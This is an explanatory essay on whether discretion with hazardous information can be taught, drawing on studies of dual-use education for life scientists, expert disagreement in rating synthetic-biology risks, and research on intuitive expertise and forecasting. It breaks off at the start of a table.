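# Whether Discretion with Sensitive Information Can Be Taught

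## What discretion requires and how its teaching is measured

Discretion with sensitive information means noticing that something could do harm if it spread, judging who may safely know it, and keeping it from everyone else. Doctors, lawyers, soldiers and bank clerks need it. So do scientists whose results could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who sometimes learn things about their systems that criminals could use.

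Employers and research funders usually rely on teaching to produce discretion, and much of the evidence on whether that works comes from three kinds of course. Life scientists take classes on dual-use research, meaning work whose results someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Young researchers in many fields take courses in the responsible conduct of research, often because a funder requires it. Office staff take security awareness training, where they learn to recognise attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or other information. None of these courses covers every part of discretion.

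### Labelled and unlabelled information

The danger is usually called an information hazard, often shortened to infohazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information also does harm, but a correction can remedy that, while it can't take a true fact out of circulation. The definition is deliberately wide, covering both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a trade secret that reaches a rival firm. It doesn't imply that anyone should withhold the information, because Bostrom set aside the question of how such harms compare with the benefits of knowledge.

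Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory is testing a new language model, a program that has learned to write text and computer code from a vast number of examples. One afternoon she discovers that, when given instructions in a certain form, the model can find serious security flaws in a kind of software that hospitals use. Nobody at the laboratory expected this. That evening, a friend who works at another laboratory asks her whether the new model has done anything surprising. No manager has seen the finding yet, and no rule mentions it.

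She could reveal the exact instructions, which Bostrom would call a data hazard, or only the general approach, which he would call an idea hazard. Even a bare "yes, it can do that" makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it, because it proves the thing is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, Bostrom's example. If the method is already in a published paper, pointing to it can still add to the risk, because a person who wants to do harm has many avenues to search and she has shortened the search (an attention hazard). Refusing with "I can't talk about hospital software" would be clumsy, and Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire.

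The friend means no harm, but he might tell colleagues, who might tell their friends. He may also work on a model with the same ability, and if so, promptly warning the right person at his laboratory could protect the hospitals. Discretion therefore requires more than never telling anyone anything.

If her employer had marked the result confidential a week earlier, her task would be much simpler. Somebody else would already have noticed the hazard and weighed it, and she would only need to know the rule, remember it and keep quiet. A teacher can make all of this concrete, including what the mark looks like and who is on the list. With unlabelled information, she has to notice and weigh the hazard herself in the few seconds before the friend expects an answer. She may also have no agreed standard to work from, since experts disagree about how hazardous particular pieces of information are.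 Many real cases fall in between. For example, a contract that covers "all unpublished results" still leaves her to decide whether "we've had a strange week" counts as a result. But the two tasks are different enough that success in teaching people to keep labelled secrets is weak evidence that discretion with unlabelled information can be taught.

### Four steps, and four ways to fail

In 1983 the psychologist James Rest concluded that moral behaviour takes at least four processes: a person has to recognise that a situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, intend to do it, and act. *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), a report by the US Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, uses Rest's model as the basis for its advice on teaching responsible conduct. Applied to discretion, the four processes are noticing that information is sensitive, weighing whether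 to share it, resolving to hold back, and holding back.

Recognising means seeing, often from slight clues, that an action could affect other people. The researcher fails here if she tells the story over dinner as a funny glitch. Judging means working out which course of action is best justified. She has to weigh what the friend could do with the answer, whom he might tell, and how knowing it might help him. She fails if she sees the danger but reasons, wrongly, that everyone will know within a month anyway. Intending means putting the moral consideration ahead of other things she wants. Bostrom remarks that anyone who gets a good idea will feel tempted to share it, and she wants to tell this story because it is her best of the year. Acting takes persistence and some technique. A person with sound judgement and good intentions may still "wilt under pressure or fatigue", as the 2002 report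 puts it, and she has to get through the friend's third question without lying, revealing the answer or becoming noticeably quiet.

The model's parts are ordered by logic more than by how people think. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* (2026) points out that people must notice a problem before they can weigh it, but the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council caution that the model is not a linear procedure and that motivation may affect sensitivity. For example, a researcher who badly wants to tell a story may be less likely to see what is wrong with telling it.

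For teachers, the important point about the four steps is that competence in one does not guarantee competence in another. Pappas and Berne (2026) stress this in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, adding that Rest meant the steps as processes, not as virtues that a person has or lacks. They think engineering schools have taught awareness and judgement far more successfully than intention and action. They also report that, across reviews of the research, measures of moral judgement explain roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in moral behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4, which is real but weak enough that many people who reason well behave badly, and many who reason poorly behave well. The figure concerns moral behaviour in general and describes differences between people, so it does not directly measure what a course on discretion would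 achieve. It is still a good reason not to assume that students whose judgement improves will also behave better.

### Skill, trait or workplace

There are three possible explanations for why some people are more discreet than others, and they lead to different predictions. The first is that discretion is a skill. Narvaez (2017), a psychologist who wrote with Rest on the four-step model, describes the steps as sets of skills that teachers can build from novice to expert, and holds that experts in moral sensitivity read a situation faster and more accurately. The second is that discretion is a trait that persists across situations and years, like being tidy. The third is that it depends mainly on workplace norms, meaning what colleagues and supervisors do, expect and let pass.

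| If discretion is mainly... | Teaching... | The same person in two workplaces... | Different people in one workplace... |
|---|---|---|---|
| a skill | improves conduct, given practice and feedback | is about equally discreet in both, if the subject matter is familiar | differ according to their training and experience |
| a trait | adds knowledge but changes conduct little | is about equally discreet in both | differ, and keep the same order for years |
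| a matter of workplace norms | changes conduct only if colleagues and supervisors back it up | is careful in one and loose in the other | behave much alike |

A study of people who change jobs could show whether workplace norms matter, but it could hardly tell a skill from a trait, because people keep both when they move. Telling those two apart requires knowing what teaching does. Comparisons within a single workplace are harder to interpret than the table suggests. A laboratory that hires only cautious people will look uniform, as if norms were the cause, even if discretion is entirely a trait.

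Each explanation faces an initial objection. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (2022) raises a difficulty for the trait account: a general value, held as a personal disposition, can predict behaviour only if it regularly leads to that behaviour, which requires it to pass through all of Rest's steps. This does not rule out the trait account, because a general moral value is vaguer than a habit of keeping quiet. Pappas and Berne hold that cultural norms predict ethical and unethical behaviour better than individual values do. Yet the National Academies committee behind the 2002 report found little empirical work on how research environments affect responsible conduct, and had to borrow from general theories of organisations. As for skill, the existence of experts does not show that a two-hour course moves anyone towards expertise.

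All three can be partly true, and their relative importance may differ by step. Noticing seems like something practice could improve. Resolving to hold back may depend more on character, and on whether colleagues thanked or mocked the last person who held back.

### The ladder of outcomes

Whether a course "works" depends on what the evaluator measures. Educators often sort outcomes into Kirkpatrick's four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (van den Hoven, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) applied these levels to courses for researchers. For discretion, it helps to split learning into two levels, making five in total. The first is satisfaction, or whether the researcher liked the course. The second is knowledge, such as whether she can say what an information hazard is and whom to consult about one. The third is her choices in vignettes,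 short written scenarios after which she says what she would do. The fourth is observed conduct, such as what she actually tells the friend. The fifth is harm avoided, such as attacks on hospitals that never happen. Each level is harder to measure than the one before and closer to what the employer cares about.

Vignettes are the type of measure most often misread. In *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026) quote one in which a journal sends the respondent a manuscript to review, the manuscript contains an insight that bears on the respondent's own unfinished paper, and the respondent picks the most appropriate of four actions. The four options reveal that something is at stake, so the item tests judgement but not noticing, which may be the step where people fail when information isn't labelled as sensitive. Testing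 noticing requires different material, such as the cases described by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, which offer clues to a problem without signalling which norm someone has broken. Some are recorded conversations, and the learner has to pick out what matters. A case for discretion might be a recording of two colleagues at lunch, with one sensitive remark in twenty minutes of gossip.

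Evidence is scarcer at the higher levels. Van den Hoven and colleagues say that studies of what researchers do outside the classroom are rare, and name one notable exception. Evaluations in the health sciences more often claim to cover behaviour. Gallant, Oddone Paolucci and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education*, reviewed 34 evaluations and found that 88% covered reaction, 85% learning, 65% behaviour and 41% results. But of the 22 that claimed to cover behaviour, 11 used written or practical assessments and nine used surveys in which participants described their own behaviour. Some of the practical assessments may have come close to real work, but a written test does not measure conduct. Gallant and colleagues also suggest that behaviour is hard to change, as well as hard to measure, where a workplace gives people no support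 or opportunity to use what they learned, which is the norms explanation again.

The measures used to evaluate responsible-conduct courses are often weak. Of the 162 articles on such courses that van Loon and colleagues collected, 112 (69%) used measures that nobody had described as validated. The reviewers found 15 measures of research practice with at least some supporting evidence. None of the 15 had evidence of test–retest reliability, meaning that a person who has not changed gets about the same score twice. Without that evidence, a rise in scores after a course is hard to interpret. None had evidence of criterion validity either, such as data showing that people who know the rules of citation also cite correctly.

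Discretion poses its own measurement problem because nobody records the times the researcher keeps quiet, and her employer may never find out if she leaks. A count of known leaks therefore depends on both how much staff disclose and how often they are caught. Someone who tells nobody anything, even a colleague who needs a warning, would also get a perfect score. Employers can partly get around these problems by staging tests, such as sending staff a simulated phishing email and counting how many fall for it, so security training has better evidence on conduct than one might expect.

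### Control groups and effect size

Pappas and Berne measured 84 engineering students before and after a course designed to strengthen intention and action, and found gains on all four measures. They present this as a sign that teaching can change what they measured in the classroom, not as evidence of transfer, which means people using their training on the job. A before-and-after comparison has another weakness, which an invented example can show.

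Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns 50 of its 100 researchers to take a course on information hazards now. The other 50 serve as the control group and take it next year. Everyone answers 20 vignettes at the start and again two months later, scoring a point for each sound choice. The course group's average rises from 11 to 14. The control group's rises from 11 to 12.5 without any teaching, perhaps because people remembered the vignettes or because a leak made the news in between. The effect of the course is therefore 14 − 12.5 = 1.5 points, half of the course group's gain. Random assignment matters because volunteers might have been more careful to begin with. Only eight of the 34 evaluations that Gallant and colleagues reviewed had a comparison group, and only one was a controlled trial.

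Different studies use different tests, so a gain of 1.5 points in one means little beside a gain of 6 in another. Researchers put them on a common scale with an effect size, most often Cohen's d. They divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around the average. If the standard deviation here is 3 points, then

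d = (14 − 12.5) / 3 = 0.5.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Without the control group, the same course would have appeared to produce a very large gain of 3 / 3 = 1.0. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person who took the course beats about 69% of the control group, so the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. With only fifty people in each group, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

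Cohen's d gives the size of an effect but doesn't show what kind of outcome the study measured. A d of 0.8 on a quiz the same afternoon may matter less than a d of 0.2 on what people tell their friends six months later. When the outcome is whether or not a person does something, percentages are easier to understand than d. If 12% of untrained staff click on the link in a fake email and 10% of trained staff do, the training has prevented one click in six.

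## Noticing a hazard: dual-use education for life scientists

Dual-use education is the teaching aimed most directly at the first step of discretion, noticing that something could do harm. It is usually based on the assumption that life scientists overlook hazards in their own work because nobody has taught them to look. There is fair evidence that many of them seldom look, but much less that courses change this. Almost none of the evidence on courses concerns what scientists do back in the laboratory.

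### What the courses teach

Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two academics at British universities who study the control of biological weapons, ran seminars for life scientists in 2004 and 2005 and later took the seminars abroad. *Current Conditions* (2011), a chapter of a review of dual-use education by the US National Research Council, reports that they held more than 130 seminars and discussions for about 2,500 scientists in 15 countries. They wanted to learn how much scientists knew about misuse and what they thought of possible oversight, and also to alert them to the danger. The seminars are therefore better evidence of what scientists knew beforehand than of what they did afterwards. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) cites the British seminars among the evidence that many life scientists don't know about dual-use issues, define them narrowly, or resist the idea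 that their own work raises any.

Other courses range from half an hour online to several weeks. One short module, from an American biodefence research centre, covers the history of biological weapons, the treaties and the relevant US laws. It then describes famous experiments: the synthesis of poliovirus from chemicals, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and a change to the mousepox virus that let it overcome some mice's inherited resistance. It ends with the story of a fictional graduate student who meets a dual-use problem in her own research, after which the learner answers a few questions and prints a certificate. The Federation of American Scientists produced eight longer modules, with links to the original papers and videos of researchers discussing their results. Rappert and Dando's seminars also led to a role-playing exercise with 16 parts, in which participants deal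 with publication, funding and oversight.

Hands-on courses mostly teach biorisk management, which covers accidents and theft as well as misuse. *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* describes a course in Pakistan, where the national biosafety association teaches the basics to sixty professionals from across the country, tests them before and after, and asks each to demonstrate the skills. The best go on to a five-day course for trainers, and the best of those to a more intensive "wet workshop". Everyone is expected to train at least seven more people. This format suits skills such as putting on protective equipment, because an instructor can see whether the trainee has done it properly, but it is harder to see whether someone would spot a dangerous detail in a draft paper.

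Teachers also have few examples to draw on. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that the United States put billions of dollars into biodefence research after 2001, much of it into the kind of work likely to cause concern, yet people have kept citing the same few experiments since 2003. Perhaps very little research is dangerous, or perhaps reviewers rarely recognise it when it is. The famous examples have also already been identified as worrying. A student who learns that the mousepox experiment caused alarm may be no better at recognising the next case, which will look different and won't have been identified in advance.

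In 2011, few life-science students were taught about dual-use issues. The National Research Council drew on surveys of university courses in several countries. In Europe, three of 142 life-science courses offered an optional biosecurity module, and another 36 at least mentioned the subject. In Britain, eight of 57 courses had material on dual use. In Japan, only three of 197 courses had a biosecurity module, but 94 discussed the use and misuse of science in some other form, so counting only courses with a labelled module would miss much of the teaching. The council's committee thought the surveys might also have missed informal teaching by senior researchers. It recommended that every life scientist receive an introduction to dual-use issues, normally as part of broader courses.

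### How often scientists think about misuse

Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed researchers at one prestigious US university in January and February 2022. They invited 347 people and received 183 responses. They discarded 56 from people who finished in under four minutes or failed an attention check, leaving responses from 127 researchers, all from laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA. Most were postdocs, graduate students or faculty, and the median laboratory experience was ten years.

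To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions. Thirty-five people answered questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about the deliberate misuse of a laboratory's biological agents, and 33 about information release, in which someone uses shared results to cause harm. The remaining 22 answered other questions, including one about who or what could be harmed if research were misused. The survey did not test education, because nobody received any teaching.

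The study's most useful feature is a pair of questions about how often participants considered a risk in their own laboratory and how often they thought a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. The researchers could then judge each participant by that participant's own standard.

| Risk | People in the group | Had formal training on it | Accepted an unofficial duty to consider it | Considered it at least as often as they said a typical scientist should |
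|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 35 | 70% | 71% | 7 of 25 |
| Deliberate misuse | 37 | 13% | 82% | 2 of 31 |
| Information release | 33 | 7% | 93% | 8 of 28 |

The groups are small, and some people skipped questions. The 7% with training on information release is about two people, and the true share at that university could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Even allowing for this uncertainty, nearly everyone accepted a duty to think about information release, hardly anyone had received formal instruction on it, and most fell short of their own standard.

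Some of the study's finer comparisons are weakly supported. Greene and colleagues conclude that participants were more likely to meet their expectations on accidents than on deliberate misuse or information release. The difference holds for deliberate misuse, but in their counts accidents (28%) and information release (29%) are nearly the same. They also report that faculty did better than everyone else. On information release, four of six faculty members met their own standard, compared with four of 22 postdocs, students and staff. That gap is large, but the faculty figure is based on only six people. Among the junior group, the most common answer was that they never, or almost never, considered misuse or information release.

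Of 91 people who estimated how much harm their laboratory could do if it were careless, 71 said none or a small amount. Many may have been right, so never thinking about misuse is not always a failure. Greene and colleagues are less sure, because information can be hazardous even when a laboratory handles no dangerous germs. They mention gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), studies of how the immune system regulates itself, and computer models of viruses. Of 17 people who answered the question about targets, most had thought about harm to the public, but far fewer had thought about crops, livestock or physical materials. Someone who thinks only about human epidemics could overlook a result that threatens a crop such as wheat.

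How often people think about risks is also an imperfect measure of noticing, because a scientist might think about them every month and still overlook the one that matters. Greene and colleagues concede that it may be better to ask what people do at particular moments, such as when they submit a grant proposal. Noticing a hazard early also matters because the scientist can still choose a different experiment, rather than possibly having to give up a paper later. Participants rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.4 out of 5 during study design and 3.3 during writing and publication.

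The respondents came from a single university, and nearly half the people invited did not reply. Greene and colleagues expect that those who didn't reply were, if anything, less interested in the subject. An older, larger survey was slightly more encouraging. The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent questionnaires to 10,000 of the association's life-science members, and about a fifth replied. Sixteen percent thought their research had dual-use potential, and 15 percent, or 260 people, said they had already made changes because of such concerns, such as to what they communicated, how they designed a study or whom they worked with. These are self-reports from people unusually willing to respond, but they suggest that some scientists notice hazards and act on them at a time when very few universities teach the subject.

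### What evaluations of courses have measured

Most evaluations measure only satisfaction or knowledge, the two lowest levels of outcome. In Azerbaijan, staff from twelve laboratories took yearly refresher training in biosafety and biosecurity, with a test before and after. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* reports that the median score rose from 30% to 75% among 97 trainees in 2013, and from 57% to 82% among 99 trainees in 2014. One person scored zero on the 2013 test after the training, and the organisers later discovered that this trainee couldn't read Azerbaijani.

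Those are large gains in knowledge, and comparing the two years gives a rough idea of how long they last. The median was 75% at the end of the first course and 57% at the start of the next. The comparison means little unless the trainees and the tests were much the same, but if they were, people had lost about 18 of the 45 points they had gained. Neither year had a control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test.

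Students do not always know more after a biosecurity seminar. *Education and Security* (Mancini, 2016), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bradford, compiles evaluations of biosecurity teaching in many countries. In one international project, 453 students answered the same questions before and after a seminar. The share who picked the correct definition of laboratory biosafety, which is about preventing accidents, fell from 63% to 49%. Mancini suspects that the students confused it with biosecurity, a concept they had just encountered, which is about preventing theft and misuse. Yet 89% of the students agreed that the overall quality of the seminar was high, so an evaluator who collected only satisfaction forms would have judged it a clear success.

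The closest measure of whether students notice hazards comes from seminars at European universities. Afterwards, 88% of the students correctly defined dual use. But when seminar leaders asked students whether any aspect of the research they studied could present a dual-use issue, only about a quarter (48 of 180) said yes. In a smaller class in Pakistan, nine of 18 did. Mancini rightly warns that such a question can't show who was correct, since some students may have worked in harmless fields. A better test would ask students to sort unfamiliar projects that experts had already agreed were hazardous or harmless, and count how many they sorted correctly. That test might be hard to build, because experts disagree about which research is of concern.

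Applying knowledge proves harder than repeating it, even when the right answer is clear. In a class on laboratory safety, every student could list the five categories of protective measure, and half could adequately explain the advantages and drawbacks of one. When the instructors then showed them a picture of a mask and asked which routes of infection it would block, only a quarter earned more than half marks.

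One professor described the same problem to Mancini in an interview. The students could define dual use and retell the case from the lecture, but the professor doubted that they could cope with a real situation. The rest of the course tested them on cases they had never seen, but there weren't enough dual-use examples to teach with some and test with others. The professor blamed the teaching, not the students, which seems fair. If noticing is a skill, people need practice on many varied cases with feedback on each, and a single lecture on mousepox doesn't give them that.

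Evidence on conduct is mostly anecdotal. Another professor told Mancini that doctoral students who had taken a new course handled solvents and protected themselves quite differently from those who hadn't. This is an observation of real behaviour, so it belongs on the fourth rung, but the professor knew which students had taken the course, and the observation concerns visible safety habits, not information. A third professor planned to compare how second-year and first-year students behaved in the laboratory. That would have been more systematic, although an extra year of experience could also explain a difference. Mancini acknowledges that evidence on behaviour and on actual risk remains scarce.

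None of these results comes from a comparison with a randomly chosen untrained group, and none shows whether a scientist later recognised a hazardous finding and handled it well. The National Research Council's *Gaps, Needs, and Potential Remedies* (2011) reports that participants at a 2009 workshop in Warsaw worried that pressure from funders would push evaluators towards whatever was easy to count, such as how many students took a course. Evaluators can also declare success without better evidence. *Effectiveness of international virtual training on biorisk management*, for example, calls an online course in Pakistan "very successful" because test scores rose and participants gave good feedback.

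### Ignorance or incentives

Some critics think dual-use education addresses the wrong problem. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, object that it casts scientists as "naive dupes" who hand dangerous knowledge to villains, and that it puts too much responsibility on individual researchers and too little on institutions. They also argue that no one can label a piece of research dangerous without knowing its context. Much laboratory skill comes only from practice and from working alongside experts, so a published method is seldom enough to make a weapon. A course that ignores this might teach students to see hazards everywhere. Marris and colleagues also cite interviews in which British scientists were far more willing to help with biosecurity if treated as guardians of their knowledge rather than as dupes.

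A related criticism is that knowing more about hazards doesn't protect a scientist who reports one from a delayed paper, a lost grant or an annoyed supervisor. Only seven participants in the survey by Greene and colleagues thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the three risks, and most thought that these pressures discouraged it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports on discussions with 46 scientists in Switzerland, a few of whom said that competition and the way institutions evaluate research discourage people from volunteering information about risks. They suggested that funders should pay extra for projects that examine these risks.

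Still, almost all the Swiss participants saw awareness-raising and open discussion as the best response. Many had reason to, since they rated awareness as low outside synthetic biology and work on dangerous germs, and graduate students said that misuse had never come up at university, even in classes on scientific integrity. They may also have preferred education because it places fewer demands on scientists than regulation, which most of the group viewed sceptically. One participant had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse, a rare report of someone noticing a hazard and acting on it.

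Defenders of education reply that incentives can't make people report a hazard they haven't noticed. They also rarely claim that teaching is enough. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion*, call for a sustained, flexible and well-supported effort, and describe education as one key component of managing biological risks. Even Marris and colleagues accept that education is worthwhile within a larger strategy, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to expect of it.

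The American survey offers some support to each side. For information release, willingness was high and instruction was almost absent, which is when teaching should help most. For accidents, 70% of participants had training, yet only seven of 25 considered the risk as often as they thought a typical scientist should. This is weaker evidence against training than it first appears, because participants thought about accidents more often than about the other risks and may have set a higher standard for them. Settling the matter would require teaching some laboratories, changing the incentives in others, and comparing how many well-founded concerns each group raises.

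Greene and colleagues make two modest recommendations that fit both views. They want courses to tell scientists that most of their colleagues also feel responsible, and to make clear whom to call about an unfamiliar risk. Norms may partly explain why scientists stay silent, since people who never hear misuse discussed at laboratory meetings may assume that nobody else cares. A scientist who notices a hazard and has nowhere to report it may well do nothing.

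### What the rules require

Official support for dual-use education is much more widespread than any requirement to provide it. The US government's 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) required institutions to train people who worked with certain dangerous agents. It covered 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*). In May 2024 the government issued a new policy that also covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A year later an executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what American laboratories must do in 2026.

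In the United States, dual use could also be taught in the general courses on responsible conduct that the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation required for many of the trainees they funded. Some lecturers included it. At the Warsaw workshop, participants disagreed about whether governments should make dual-use teaching compulsory. Supporters thought that only a requirement would overcome crowded timetables and indifferent departments, while opponents objected to government mandates in principle or doubted that there were enough teachers and materials.

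International bodies mostly encourage dual-use education rather than require it. In 2011, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, agreed to review relevant science every year and named education as a topic. The World Health Organization's guidance on responsible life science (WHO, 2022) includes education and awareness-raising among its tools, but is not legally binding. *Biorisk Governance* (Opatowski, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, finds that the subject is still often overlooked in teaching and that awareness of it is low. Academics at London Metropolitan University are campaigning for an international education network with a formal link to the convention.

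A training requirement based on a list of agents, like the 2014 American one, reaches the people who already have the most reason to think about misuse. It might never cover a scientist who models viruses on a computer. Even with a list, specialists may not know whether the policy applies to their workplace. When Gillum and colleagues asked American biosafety and biosecurity professionals in 2024 whether their workplace conducted research that fell under the DURC policy, 50 of the 407 who answered did not know.

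## Judging a hazard: whether experts agree

A scientist who notices that a result could do harm must still judge how much harm it could do and who may safely know about it. A course can improve that judgement only if some answers are better than others and the teacher can tell which. One way to check is to give experienced people and beginners the same cases. If judging hazards is a skill, the experienced people should agree with one another more than the beginners do and be right more often. For dual-use research, there is little evidence on agreement, and what exists is discouraging. There is almost no evidence on who is right.

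### Eighteen experts and four projects

In 2021, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recruited 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students for *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025). Each participant assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, a competition in which student teams spend a summer on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes. The projects dealt with insect vectors (insects that carry something between hosts), amino acids that cells don't normally use, immune escape, and psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of them, but a pilot survey of other experts had suggested that all four were worrying enough to deserve one.

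Participants read four to eight pages about a project and worked through questions adapted from the US government's guide to assessing dual-use research. These covered what harm could follow, how bad and how likely it would be, and what benefits the project might bring. Participants then rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight precautions the team should seriously consider, from more training to stopping altogether. Many people skipped some projects, so 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students rated each one.

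| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the share of synthetic biology with DURC potential | 46% | 48% |
| Thought that synthetic biologists are too cautious | none | 29% |
| Average risk rating (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Average risk rating for the psilocybin project | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| Precautions recommended per project (out of 8) | 2.43 | 3.61 |

The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed with each other. On two of the four projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Their estimates of how much synthetic biology has the potential to be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%, and varied more than the students' estimates. Some of that variation may come from the wording of the question, since "has the potential" could mean anything from "conceivably" to "probably". But Greene, Alexanian and Palmer also found no sign that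 experts rated the projects more uniformly than students, which they had expected because experts share a body of knowledge. With so few experts, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The experts didn't agree on what to do, either. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project gave the same verdict on about 60% of the precautions, which is close to what chance would produce. Experts recommended about 30% of the precautions on average, and two people who each picked 30% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). Agreement was higher, at 81%, on modifying or stopping a project, mainly because few experts recommended either. It was only 53% on the six milder precautions, which included the one closest to discretion, managing what the team communicated.

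Two of the eight experts who gave a verdict on the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all such experts share that view, a random panel of five, the minimum size under US policy, has a 24% chance of including none of them (0.75⁵). For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. The samples are tiny, but these figures show how whether a project goes ahead could depend on who reviews it.

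Experience does seem to change people's answers. Experts rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky than students did and recommended fewer precautions, though they were no more confident in their ratings. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer suggest that experts may have seen promising ideas fail more often and may better understand the burden of precautions. On psilocybin, the two groups may simply have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use. Nobody knows how dangerous the projects were, so nobody can say which group was closer to the truth.

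The study also included a small test of something like teaching. Students rated each project right after reading about it and again after answering the guided questions. The questions made no detectable difference to the average rating, either overall (p = 0.83) or for any single project. Individual students may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the average. They also received no new facts or feedback, so a real course might do better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that guiding people through the right questions is enough to shift their judgement.

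Greene, Alexanian and Palmer point out several reasons why their study may exaggerate disagreement. Real reviewers usually confer, but the participants worked alone and couldn't ask the teams for more information. The projects were also borderline cases, because the competition's rules exclude the most dangerous work and the pilot survey had screened out the plainly safe projects. This seems to me only a partial excuse, because borderline cases are where a laboratory most needs expert judgement. Boddie and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, also found diverse opinions among specialists about how likely a biological attack is.

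### When experience produces expertise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the work offers cues that reliably go with what happens next, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unmistakable feedback.

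Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified the cues they had relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then built a course to teach the cues to new nurses. This is probably the best model for teaching any kind of judgement, but it requires experts who have already learned from seeing how cases turn out.

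People who decide whether to disclose dangerous information see few cases and rarely learn how they turn out. According to figures collected in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. At that rate, a referee who read 50 papers a year would see one such paper every 53 years. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent three of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. Reviewers also can't learn from any hazardous papers they failed to recognise.

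Feedback is even scarcer than cases. If a published result helps someone cause harm, the harm may come years later, and the attacker is unlikely to cite the paper. The opposite mistake, withholding a harmless result, is even harder to detect, because nobody hears about a vaccine that another laboratory would have developed from it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings in which this happens, and give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. Disclosure decisions have a milder version of the problem. If no attack follows, a scientist who published a worrying result may conclude that publishing was safe, while one who withheld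 a similar result may conclude that secrecy worked. Both become more confident without learning whether they made the right decision.

One objection is that these conditions apply to quick intuition, while a scientist with a difficult result can usually take time to think about a decision on a paper, though not about a friend's question over dinner. But the reviewers in the iGEM study had written material and structured questions, and they still disagreed. Careful reasoning about the chance of misuse requires facts about misuse, and few are available.

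Some parts of the judgement are easier to learn. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually expert in only some of their tasks, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell which. A virologist may be an excellent judge of whether a method would work in another laboratory, because experiments regularly answer that sort of question. The same virologist may have no idea how many people would want to misuse the method, yet feel just as sure of their estimate. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is.

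### Forecasting, where judgements get a score

Forecasting world events looks at least as difficult as judging a hazard, and Kahneman and Klein regard long-range political forecasting as close to hopeless. But when forecasts cover shorter periods, forecasters find out whether they were right. Between 2011 and 2013, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment run in the tournament on 199 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to about 45 minutes of training and others to none. The more successful of two training modules taught people to start from how often similar events had happened,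 average several estimates, and guard against overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues marked the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. These are the average scores of people who worked alone, at different stages in the life of a question:

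| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
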